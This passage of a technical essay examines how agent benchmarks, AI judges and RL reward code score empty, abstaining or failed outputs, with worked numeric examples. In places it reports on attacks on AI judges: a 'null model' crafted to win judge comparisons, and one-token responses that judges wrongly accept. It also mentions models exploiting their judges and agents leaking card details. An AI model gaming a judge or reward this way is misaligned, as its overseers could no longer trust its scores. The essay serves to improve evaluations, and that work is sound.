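On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, an agent that left the τ-bench database untouched could score either 1 or 0, depending on how the conversation ended. HAL ran the airline tasks with many models. Its page *TAU-bench Airline* listed 26 runs, and 13 of them scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%.

But some of those scores were too low. HAL had used two harnesses, one written for τ-bench and a general-purpose one called Generalist. τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends, for instance when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that Generalist often sent a closing message and quit before the conversation had formally ended. The grader ran on 98% of the specialised harness's conversations but only 51%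 of Generalist's, and the rest received a default score of 0.

Liu used the benchmark's own rule to grade the missing conversations on the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap between the harnesses. But most of the gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, where an agent passes by changing nothing. On tasks that require a change, the rate rose from 28% to 33%. This smaller rise is better evidence of lost successes, because all 23 newly passing conversations contain the required change.

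HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a notice that Generalist's scores are lower bounds. HAL also has a smaller version of the test, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. Its examples of reasons for dropping the others include wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and dates in the past, but not agents passing by doing nothing.

### Other tests that trivial output passes

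Zhu and colleagues found the τ-bench fault while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which checks whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to test, whether a passing result means the agent succeeded, and whether the developers report known weaknesses. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults on the first point, seven on the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only GAIA reported how a trivial agent performs.

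Several of the faults let an agent pass with little or no work:

- **WebArena**, a test of web browsing, includes tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". Its AI judge accepted an empty reply as correct on these.
- **τ-bench** has a few tasks whose required text appears word for word in the database. An agent that prints the whole database scores 40% on airline tasks and 9.6% on retail tasks. Most of this comes from leaving the database unchanged, and the printed text adds only 2 and 3.6 points.
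- **KernelBench** compares the output of a GPU program with a reference on random inputs. Some functions give the same output for all of them. For example, relu(x − 2) replaces negative values of x − 2 with 0, so if x is always between 0 and 1, a program that outputs only zeros passes.

Verifiers written by AI can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues asked seven coding agents, all running the same model, to write verifiers for 33 Terminal-Bench tasks. The official tests rejected an empty run on every task, but the AI-written verifiers did so on only 64% to 94% of tasks, depending on the agent. In some of the remaining cases, the verifier returned no verdict, which the researchers counted as an error.

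A task from a related science benchmark shows how inaction can pass a test. The task is to write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasound recordings, and it comes with a placeholder program that always answers with the plate's centre. One AI-written verifier used recordings of an undamaged plate. With no damage to find, it could check only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. A second verifier added simulated damage at three known points and allowed an error of 3 cm. The placeholder failed because each point was 5.7 cm from the centre.

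### "I don't know" and wrong answers

Right-or-wrong grading has the opposite problem. An answer of "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a made-up answer that is wrong, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −p, and the model has a probability c of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

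c − p(1 − c)

This is greater than 0 when

c > p / (1 + p)

| Penalty for an error (p) | Answering pays if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. A penalty of 1/3 removes the expected gain from blind guessing on a four-option test. Evaluators can also give partial credit a for abstaining. With a penalty of p, answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above (a + p)/(1 + p). A credit of 0.25 with no penalty therefore sets the same 25% threshold as a penalty of 1/3 with no credit.

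Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten widely used evaluations they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that extra tests for false statements will help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose instead stating a confidence threshold t in each question and penalizing errors by t/(1 − t), which is the formula above solved for p.

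OpenAI illustrated the argument with results from SimpleQA, its 2024 test of short factual questions. Each answer is graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Score if p = 0 | Score if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer reverses the order.

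A separate category for abstentions doesn't remove the incentive to guess if the summary score still rewards it. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted ones. With C correct answers, A attempts and N questions, it equals

F = 2C / (N + A)

Answering one more question raises a model's expected F-score if the chance of being correct exceeds half the current F-score. That threshold is C/(N + A), where C is the number of correct answers, N the number of questions and A the number attempted. A model with an F-score of 60% gains by answering whenever its answer has more than a 30% chance of being correct.

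AA-Omniscience, a newer knowledge test from the company Artificial Analysis, sets p = 1 and reports the result on a scale from −100 to 100. When it launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0, matching or beating all but those three. A model that answered every question and got half of them wrong would also score 0, so readers need the three underlying shares as well as the index.

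### Abstention by agents

Errors by agents can do far more harm than a wrong answer to a quiz question. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that web-agent benchmarks give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. They also found cases in their own logs where agents booked flights with the wrong card. No single penalty p suits both a harmless mistake and a leaked card number, so a fair score would have to depend on the kind of error.

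*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how scoring only completed tasks encourages agents to proceed without the information they need. AgentBench, for example, checks some database tasks by comparing the final table with the correct one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked it first. An agent that stops to ask uses up turns and may not finish the task.

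Telling models not to guess causes its own problems, as in AssistantBench, a test of web research whose prompt includes this instruction. Kapoor and colleagues found that some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld answers even after finding the right information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. The models also got conflicting instructions for when they found nothing. The benchmark's instructions required a blank answer, while the harness's required an answer plus a separate marker set to "false". Some models put their reason for abstaining in the answer field, and the grader treated it as an attempted answer. This lowered their accuracy and their precision, the quality of the answers they did give.

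### When users need an answer

There is a good case for counting abstentions as failures. If someone needs an answer and has no other source, "I don't know" leaves them without one. When errors are easy to detect, a wrong attempt does little more harm than abstaining. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can discard a bad patch in seconds, so a coding model should usually try. In that setting, the correct penalty for a wrong answer is close to zero, and ordinary accuracy is a sensible score.

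Accuracy is also harder to game than a score that ignores abstentions, which a model could max out at 100% by correctly answering only the easiest of 1,000 questions. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, who want agents to pause more often, accept that refusing legitimate requests is also a failure.

These arguments justify giving an abstention no credit for usefulness, but not scoring it the same as an error where errors do damage, as in medicine or payments. The right penalty depends on how the model is used, and readers can choose their own if a benchmark reports correct answers, errors and abstentions separately.

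Another solution is to test for both wrongly acting and wrongly refusing. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair, while the other has a single change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence. The agent earns credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability a on each task passes a(1 − a) of the pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

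An empty result doesn't earn credit for abstaining either. The agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification, and an AI judge reads its final message. If the task would have changed something, a program also checks that the agent did not make the change. This catches agents that cancel a flight before reporting that they can't rebook it. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half. The method's weak point is its reliance on the AI judge, especially in the half of the tasks that only ask for information, where the judge alone decides the result.

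### Blank and incoherent output in harm tests

Blank or garbled text gets the best possible score on a test that counts harmful outputs, because it contains nothing harmful. A change that only breaks a model can therefore make it appear safer.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models to write insecure code and found that some then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. The researchers discarded answers with a coherence score below 50 and called the rest misaligned if their alignment score was below 30. The judge could label an answer as a refusal instead of rating its alignment.

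Removing these answers changes the denominator, and that can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models each give 1,000 answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent answers | 900 | 300 |
| Refusals | 50 | 100 |
| Incoherent answers | 50 | 600 |
| Harmful answers, all coherent | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful share of all answers | 9% | 6% |
| Harmful share of coherent answers | 10% | 20% |

Model B looks safer if the test counts every answer, but twice as harmful if it counts only coherent ones. The first figure is the correct one for estimating how often the model, as it is, will produce harmful text. The second is more relevant to how training changed the model's behaviour, or to what might happen if someone fixed its incoherence.

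The second figure can mislead, like any score that drops items, for instance if Model B breaks down mainly on the most dangerous questions. Treating incoherent answers as missing and refusals as harmless gives worst-case bounds of 9% to 14% for Model A and 6% to 66% for Model B. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show which model would be more harmful if both were coherent.

Refusals create the same choice in privacy tests. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tested 15 agents that operate a computer, reports four figures: usefulness, leakage of private information, the refusal rate, and leakage among only the tasks the agent engaged with. If refusals never leak anything, the two leakage figures are related by

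overall leakage = (1 − refusal rate) × leakage when engaged

An agent that refuses 60% of tasks and leaks information in half of the rest leaks in 20% of all tasks. An agent that never refuses and leaks in 30% of tasks looks worse, but it leaks less often in the tasks it attempts (30% versus 50%). The two agents still attempted different sets of tasks, so a fairer comparison would use only the tasks that both attempted.

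Some researchers combine usefulness and safety in one score. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents can finish ordinary tasks without revealing sensitive conclusions drawn from several tools. With CR as the share of tasks completed and LR as the share with a leak, its summary is

H = 2 · CR · (1 − LR) / (CR + 1 − LR)

An agent that does nothing has CR = 0 and LR = 0, so it scores 0 instead of appearing perfectly safe. But an agent that completes every task and leaks information every time has CR = 1 and LR = 1, so it also scores 0.

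## Metrics and AI judges with nothing to judge

The score H, which combines usefulness with privacy, is undefined for an agent that completes no tasks (CR = 0) and leaks information on every task (LR = 1), because the formula becomes 0/0. Many common metrics are ratios that can also become 0/0, so the software that computes them needs a rule for that case. Systems that use AI judges need a similar rule for when a judge's reply contains no usable verdict.

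### Precision without positive predictions

Suppose a monitor reads an AI agent's logs and flags the suspicious ones. Its precision is the share of flagged logs that really were suspicious. With TP for correct flags and FP for false alarms,

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A monitor that flags nothing has a precision of 0/0. scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, has a setting called `zero_division` for this case. Its *sklearn.metrics.precision score* lists four options, with "warn" as the default. A classifier with four categories can show what each option does. Its precision is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three of them, and it never predicts the fourth.

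| `zero_division` | Precision on the fourth category | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "warn" (default) | 0, plus a warning | 0.60 |
| 0.0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| np.nan | Not a number | 0.80, from three categories |

If k of n categories have no predictions, scoring them 1 instead of 0 raises the average by k/n, which is 25 points here. The program shows a warning when it runs, but the saved result contains only 0.60.

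Whether 0 is fair depends on whether there were any incidents to find. If the monitor missed five real incidents, its recall (the share of real incidents that it flagged) is 0/5 = 0, which needs no default and already shows the failure. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is also 0/5. Its formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correctly flagged incidents, FP counts false alarms and FN counts missed incidents.

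If the logs contained no incidents, the monitor was right to raise no alarms. Recall and F1 are then 0/0 too, and defaulting them to 0 gives the worst possible score to a monitor that made no mistakes. "No false alarms in 500 clean logs" is a real measurement, but it doesn't show whether the monitor would catch an incident.

### Answers that make no claims

Many chatbots look up documents and answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers often measure such a system's faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. *Faithfulness*, from the manual for the open-source evaluation toolkit Ragas, describes the calculation. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against the documents. In the manual's example, the answer says Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The document supports the country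 but gives the date as 14 March, so the score is 1/2.

An answer of "I don't know" makes no claims about the subject, so its faithfulness is 0/0. The Ragas manual and the *Faithfulness* page in the manual for DeepEval, a rival toolkit, both give the ratio but no rule for this case. In the code, DeepEval returns 1, a perfect score, while Ragas returns NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results.

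In *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, aldrinjenson (2024) reported Ragas' NaNs as a bug. A developer replied that Ragas returns NaN because an answer like "sorry not possible" isn't unfaithful, so it shouldn't get a score.

Suppose a system answers ten questions. Seven answers make claims and have an average faithfulness of 0.80, and the other three make none.

| Rule for the three answers | Calculation | Average |
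|---|---|---|
| Score them 1 | (5.6 + 3)/10 | 0.86 |
| Leave them out | 5.6/7 | 0.80 |
| Score them 0 | 5.6/10 | 0.56 |
| Keep the NaNs in the sum | NaN/10 | NaN |

A second system that makes claims in all ten answers and averages 0.84 would score lower than this one under the first rule and higher under the next two. With a default of 1, a system that declined every question would score a perfect 1.00.

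Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, advises against treating a system's statement that it can't answer as a claim or penalizing it, because that would punish honesty. This is a good argument against a default score of 0, but it doesn't settle whether such an answer should score 1 or be left out of the average. Leaving it out seems better, since an answer without claims is no evidence that a system uses its sources well. But a system could then score well by answering only easy questions, so readers also need the number of answers scored, as in "0.80 on the seven answers that made claims, out of ten".

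An evaluator can also avoid the problem by pooling claims across answers and dividing the number of supported claims by the total. An "I don't know" then adds nothing to either number and needs no default score. deepset's *FaithfulnessEvaluator*, part of the Haystack toolkit, instead scores each answer and averages the scores. The drawback of pooling is that it gives long answers more weight. Suppose six answers make 5 supported claims each, and a seventh makes 20 unsupported ones. The average over answers is 6/7, or about 0.86, while the pooled score is 30/50, or 0.60.

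### Undefined scores and lost ones

Faithfulness can also come out as NaN because the measurement failed. One user in aldrinjenson's thread tested an answer giving the date of the first Super Bowl. The judge, an old GPT-3.5 model, correctly extracted the claim but then kept writing, inventing questions and answers about company bosses and capital cities until it reached its length limit. The score was NaN, even though the answer made a clear claim. By default, Ragas also returns NaN for any row on which a metric fails, instead of stopping with an error.

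These two kinds of NaN call for different treatment. If the three answers in the example made no claims, they have no true score, and 0.80 is the average for all the answers that did make claims. If the judge failed on three ordinary answers, each has an unknown true score, and the average over all the answers could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.86. A reader can't tell which case applies from a file that records only "NaN".

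The program that computes the average also needs a rule for NaN, because any sum that includes NaN is itself NaN. Haystack's faithfulness score used to become NaN if a single query failed. According to deepset's *Haystack 2.31.0*, the notes for a 2026 release, the average now skips failed queries and the software logs a warning. This is more convenient but slightly riskier, because the average looks complete to anyone who hasn't seen the warning, whereas nobody could have mistaken NaN for a score.

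The same release handles missing scores in two other ways. Haystack treats a missing score as minus infinity when it merges and sorts lists of answers, so answers without scores go last. It treats a missing score as 0 when it rescales the scores of documents from several searches. Each rule prevents a crash, but a developer who knows one could easily guess the others wrong.

### Claims that the documents don't address

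A judge may also find claims but no evidence about them. DeepEval's manual counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the documents, which is a weaker test than Ragas' requirement that the documents support it. eyanpen, in *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, describes a case where this mattered. A system gave a detailed technical answer about how a 5G network sets up a connection, but the retrieved text was only a table of contents. The judge returned "idk" for all 20 claims, and since none was a contradiction, the score was

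(20 − 0)/20 = 1.00

The software also generated an explanation saying that the answer "fully aligns with the retrieval context". With the optional setting `penalize_ambiguous_claims`, which counts "idk" as a failure, the score would have been 0.00.

The score of 0.00 is correct if the evaluator wants to know whether the documents support the answer, since "idk" means they don't. If the bar is only that the answer doesn't contradict the documents, 1.00 is correct but nearly uninformative, because a table of contents can hardly contradict anything. DeepEval's manual describes the metric both ways. In its section on the calculation, claims only have to avoid contradicting the documents, but according to its answers to common questions, the metric rewards only supported claims.

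If the aim is to estimate how many claims are true, the "idk" verdicts are missing values, and the two settings give the worst-case bounds. With 12 supported claims, 4 contradicted ones and 4 marked "idk", the default setting counts the "idk" claims as true and gives 16/20 = 80%, while the strict setting counts them as false and gives 12/20 = 60%. An evaluator can compute both scores from a single set of verdicts.

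The strict setting lowers the scores of systems that summarize well, because it penalizes "idk" verdicts. eyanpen found that the judge also returned "idk" for a fair summary of detailed documents, since no single passage stated it directly.

### From a judge's reply to a number

Most AI judges write text, which a program must turn into a number. MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), is an early and much-copied example. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and scores every answer in four steps:

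1. The program puts the question and the model's answer into a prompt that asks for a rating from 1 to 10 in double square brackets.
2. The judge writes a short explanation and, normally, a rating.
3. The program searches the text for a number in that format.
4. If it finds none, it stores −1.

The script that prints the results removes every −1 before averaging, but a plain average of the raw file includes them. If 8 of the 160 ratings are unreadable and the rest average 8.0, the script prints 8.0, while the raw average is (152 × 8 − 8)/160 = 7.55. A person can easily spot a −1 in the file because it is outside the scale, but code that simply averages the column will count it as a rating.

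OpenAI's grading service, which the company is phasing out, makes missing grades harder to notice by recording them as 0. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the service gives a grade of 0 if an AI judge returns something other than a number. It also returns 0 if a grader written in Python crashes or returns an invalid value, though it marks that result as invalid.

The manual suggests telling the judge to return −1.0 when the input doesn't meet some condition. However, the service moves any score outside the developer's chosen range to the nearest limit. With a range of 0 to 1, the −1.0 becomes 0 and looks the same as a bad answer. Widening the range to include −1 would preserve the value, but the −1.0 would then count as an extremely bad score in any average.

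A default of 0 isn't always a low score. On a scale from −1 to 1 it is the midpoint, and on a penalty scale from −10 to 0 it is the best possible score. OpenAI's service lets developers combine several graders in a formula, where a default of 0 can raise the total. For example, if the formula is quality minus rudeness, a reply that scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for rudeness should get 0.3. If the rudeness grader fails and returns 0, the reply gets 0.8 instead.

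Other programs don't invent a score when something fails. MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, can run DeepEval's metrics, and if one fails, it stores the error instead of a score. DeepEval has an optional mode in which a separate model called Jev checks each claim. If a call to Jev fails, a language model checks the claim instead. The verdict is real but comes from a different grader, so scores might shift a little when Jev's service is unreliable.

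| Program | Problem | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | No rating in the judge's reply | −1, which the results script drops |
| OpenAI, AI judge | Reply is not a number | 0 |
| OpenAI, Python grader | Crash or invalid value | 0, marked as invalid |
| Ragas | Metric fails on a row | NaN |
| deepset | Failed query | NaN, which the average skips with a warning |
| MLflow | DeepEval metric fails | The error, with no number |
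| DeepEval, optional mode | Call to Jev fails | A language model's verdict |

The formula for unreadable answers extends to any default value d. If the judge's verdict is unusable for a share u of answers, and those answers deserve an average score of q, the default changes the overall score by

u · (d − q)

A default above q therefore raises the score, and one below q lowers it. Dropping the answers the judge fails to score is harmless only if it fails equally often on good and bad answers.

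A fallback value from one program can crash the next program that reads it. In a bug report from Red Hat, a software company, the judge sometimes left out a field that a Ragas metric expected. Ragas recorded NaN, and the program that summarized the results then crashed while computing statistics. The crash at least made the missing score visible, but the fault was hard to reproduce because the judge's output varied from run to run.

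Clearer instructions can prevent some of these failures. OpenAI's service prompts the judge for a fixed structure with separate fields for reasoning and result. Langfuse recommends asking for one entry per claim and doing the arithmetic in ordinary code. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests grading each aspect of a task with a separate judge. This also means that one unreadable reply loses the grade for one aspect rather than the whole score.

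Anthropic also advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it doesn't make up a verdict. The missing data then stays visible, but this doesn't help if the next step counts "Unknown" as a pass, as DeepEval's treatment of "idk" shows.

### Judges that approve empty answers

Even when every reply is readable, a judge may give a good mark to an answer with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, then asked whether the response matched the correct answer. Every "yes" was therefore a false positive.

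The fault appeared in many models and across different tests and prompts. For some combinations of judge, test and phrase, the false-positive rate was over 50%. To fix this, the researchers took only the opening sentences of solutions to about 20,000 problems, labelled them as wrong and added them to a new judge's training data. The new judge accepted almost none of the empty responses.

In an earlier study of deliberate cheating, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a "null model" that returns the same text for every question and answers none of them. They designed that text to mislead the judge, a version of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, the null model won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. It also scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

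The 2025 result matters more for missing data because short fragments occur by accident. For example, a model that hits its length limit early may produce only an opening phrase. If a share b of a model's answers is empty and the judge accepts a share f of those, the score rises by b · f. If 10% of answers are empty and the judge accepts half of them, the score rises by 5 unearned percentage points.

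Both studies used judges that are now well out of date, so evaluators can't apply their figures to current ones. They can measure their own judge's false-positive rate by mixing known empty answers into each batch. If the judge rejects all of 200 such answers, its true false-positive rate for answers of that type is probably below 1.5%. A simple program can also catch blank answers before they reach the judge, but it won't catch a long, irrelevant text. For that, OpenAI recommends comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts. A model that has learned to exploit the judge will get high scores from it and low scores from the experts.

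### Why omissions are hard to notice

An answer can be fluent and accurate but leave out something essential, such as a warning that two medicines are dangerous together. To score it correctly, a judge has to notice the omission.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed parts of poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, then gave models both the original and the shortened version and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, scored only 69.6% F1, even though the texts averaged just 5,000 tokens. Models were already good at the opposite task of finding an unusual sentence hidden in a long document.

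The researchers' explanation is based on attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from other parts of its input. The model can attend to an inserted sentence, but a deleted sentence leaves nothing in the shortened text to attend to. Models did better when a placeholder marked each gap, which supports this explanation, but the evidence is limited because placeholders also turn the task into a simple search for markers.

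Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models may do much better. But a judge's task can be harder than AbsenceBench, because the judge often has no complete version to compare against and has to work out what a good answer would have included.

Evaluators can spot omissions more easily if they list the required content in advance. They can then replace "Is anything missing?" with specific questions such as "Does the answer warn about taking these medicines together?" For research agents, Anthropic recommends checking both that sources support the claims and that the answer includes certain key facts. The second check also catches blank reports, which would pass the first because they contain no unsupported claims.

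### Rubric items that reward silence

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge checks one by one. Some criteria are prohibitions, such as "does not invent a source" or "does not recommend a dose", and an empty answer satisfies every prohibition.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, six for things the answer should do and four for things it should not. If each satisfied item earns a point, an empty answer scores 40% because it avoids all four errors. The rubric can instead give the prohibitions negative points, so that an answer loses a point for each error but gains nothing for avoiding one. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, works this way and divides the total by the maximum possible score.

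| Answer | Required items met (of 6) | Errors made (of 4) | Points for avoiding errors | Points lost for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 4/10 = 40% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 5/10 = 50% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Poor | 2 | 3 | 3/10 = 30% | −1/6 = −17% |

Both methods rank the three answers in the same order, because their point totals differ by a fixed amount for any given rubric, here 4. But a score of 40% suggests that the model has some ability, while most readers would expect a blank page to score 0%. The choice of method can also change the result if the benchmark has a pass mark or averages tasks with different numbers of prohibitions.

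Both methods also rank the empty answer above the poor one, which makes sense where errors do damage. To measure skill, however, an evaluator can first check whether the response attempts the task and count the prohibitions only if it does. The empty answer then scores 0% even under the first method.

Anthropic warns about one-sided tests. For example, a test that checks only whether a model searches the web when it should may produce a model that searches for almost everything. By the same logic, a rubric made up mostly of prohibitions can push developers towards models that do as little as possible.

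### Items that don't apply

Some items, such as "the citations are accurate", may not apply to an answer. Suppose four of ten items don't apply, and the answer meets three of the other six. Counting the four as met gives 70%, counting them as failed gives 30%, and leaving them out gives 50%.

Leaving them out is the fairest choice if the task itself makes them irrelevant, as with an item about children's doses in a question about an adult. The score is then

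score = Σ wᵢaᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢaᵢ

where wᵢ is the item's weight, aᵢ is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it doesn't, and sᵢ is the judge's score for it. If no item applies, the formula is 0/0 and the evaluator should report no score.

Dropping items that don't apply is less fair when the answer itself determines which items apply. Suppose two answers both meet four items, and a fifth item asks whether citations are accurate. One answer cites a source wrongly and scores 4/5 = 80%. The other cites nothing, so the fifth item is dropped and it scores 4/4 = 100%, which is 20 points higher.

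If the task calls for citations, the rubric should include a separate item for having any. The answer with the wrong citation then scores 5/6 = 83%. The answer without citations fails the new item and scores 4/5 = 80% if the accuracy item is still excluded, or 4/6 = 67% if accuracy also counts as failed. The lower score makes sense if a missing citation is at least as bad as a wrong one. Evaluators can keep the denominator the same for every answer by deciding which items apply to each task before they see any answers.

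## Failed reward checks during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses each score to adjust the model, usually without anyone reading the individual answers. When a failed check produces a default score, the harm depends on what the algorithm compares that score with.

### How GRPO uses rewards

Many developers train reasoning models with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, from the manual for its training library TRL, explains the method. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a grader gives each answer a reward. The program then converts the rewards into advantages:

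advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Each answer's advantage depends on the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group, so one false reward changes the advantage of every answer in the group.

Take four answers to a mathematics problem. A, B and D are correct, C is wrong, and the verifier times out on D. The advantages depend on how the program treats the timeout:

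| Treatment of D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward of 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Stored as 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stored as 0, but D causes no update | +1 | +1 | −1 | None |
| Left out of the group entirely | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 | None |

If D's failed check is stored as 0, the correct answer D gets the same penalty as the wrong answer C. Masking D (leaving it out of both the update and the group's statistics) keeps the other three answers' advantages closest to their true values. Cancelling only D's update keeps D from being penalized, but its false 0 still lowers the group's mean, so C gets a smaller penalty than it should.

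A single timeout has its largest effect on easy prompts. If all G answers to a prompt are correct, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the model doesn't change. If one check times out and the program stores a reward of 0, that correct answer gets an advantage of −√(G − 1). This is −1.73 in a group of four, −2.65 in a group of eight and −3.87 in a group of sixteen. If 2% of checks fail at random, about 15% of groups of eight correct answers contain at least one false zero.

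Some trainers discard groups with equal rewards to use computing time on more informative prompts. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, a manual page for the training library NeMo RL, describes such a filter, called dynamic sampling. It removes all-correct groups that the verifier scored properly but keeps those in which the verifier wrongly gave a correct answer zero. As the model learns to solve its training problems, verifier failures can therefore make up a growing share of the remaining training signal.

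If the failures are random, the false updates mostly cancel out over many groups, because the punished answers are no different from the others. But the updates add up if the failures keep affecting the same kind of answer. For example, if checks on long algebraic expressions often time out, the model learns to avoid such expressions even when they are correct.

When every check in a group fails, all the rewards are 0 and the group causes no update, but the logged average still falls. Suppose ten groups of equal size each have a true average reward of 0.60, and every check fails in two of them. The logged average is then 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48. A developer could easily mistake this for a decline in the model's ability.

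### Verifier failures in NeMo RL

NeMo RL's mathematics verifier produced false zeros of this kind. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* shows that version 0.3.0 calls Math-Verify, the parser Hugging Face also used to repair its leaderboard. If Math-Verify raises an error or times out, the program catches the failure, stores 0.0, and returns the message "Environment: incorrect", just as it would for a wrong answer. It also hides Math-Verify's printed output and most of its log messages, and doesn't count the failures.

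A draft change from April 2026 would add a validity flag so that the trainer could tell a caught failure from a real 0. NVIDIA had apparently not adopted it by July 2026, when the library's manual listed no function for reward validity. NVIDIA's *Environments for GRPO Training* listed observations, rewards, end markers and optional answer texts as the outputs of one environment, but no validity flag. Manuals sometimes lag behind the code, so NVIDIA may have adopted the change without documenting it yet.

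NVIDIA's companion library, NeMo Gym, does keep some failures separate. NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.rollout_reverification* describes a tool that reads a separate file of failures, finds those labeled "judge_failed" and reruns only the check, leaving the model's answers unchanged. The tool also warns users that the merged results contain rewards from two sources. If someone has changed the judge between the two runs, the recovered answers would be scored by a different standard.

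NeMo RL's trainer also has settings that give a fixed negative advantage to invalid tool calls and malformed reasoning. A developer may reasonably want to penalize those faults, but the model can't learn anything useful from a penalty for a crashed verifier.

### Why programmers choose zero

A single check on a long, degenerate answer can block the entire training loop, according to a warning in the source code of verl, a training library with code from ByteDance. The library therefore offers an optional time limit. If a check exceeds the limit, the program prints a message, stores 0.0 as the score and continues.

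Zero is often the right reward in such cases, because an answer that repeats itself for thousands of words is probably wrong. But the same default also applies to slow symbolic comparisons, which are mentioned in the same code comment and could just as well involve a correct answer in an unusual form.

Repairs to verl show that time limits are hard to get right. Math-Verify's time limit works only in a program's main thread, but verl ran its checks in other threads. In a proposed repair, yyDing1 (2025) cited a bug report titled "math_verify reward return 0 when using async" and moved the checks into separate processes. Another developer had stopped the crashes by removing the time limits, but according to MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, the program then hung indefinitely on some answers.

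MaxwellJryao proposed restoring the limits by running each check in its own process, with an outer limit of 30 seconds. An automated reviewer found that the new code also had a silent default. If Math-Verify was not installed, the code would catch the error and return 0.0. MaxwellJryao then changed the code to log such errors. The proposal was still open in April 2026.

A default that affects every answer is easier to notice than one that affects only a few. *fix math reward verifier* (xssstory, 2025) repaired the mathematics verifier of AReaL, another training library, in July 2025. One of the fixes is titled "reward is always -5". A constant reward makes every advantage 0, so the model stops learning and the logged average stays constant. If only 5% of checks fail, the average drops slightly and training otherwise looks normal.

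Another option is to repeat the attempt. Tinker, a training service, has a setting called `RetryOnFailure` that reruns failed attempts in fresh environments, allowing three retries per group by default. As in evaluation, restarting from the beginning favours short attempts if long ones crash more often. During training, this bias also affects which answers the model learns from.

### Empty rewards in TRL

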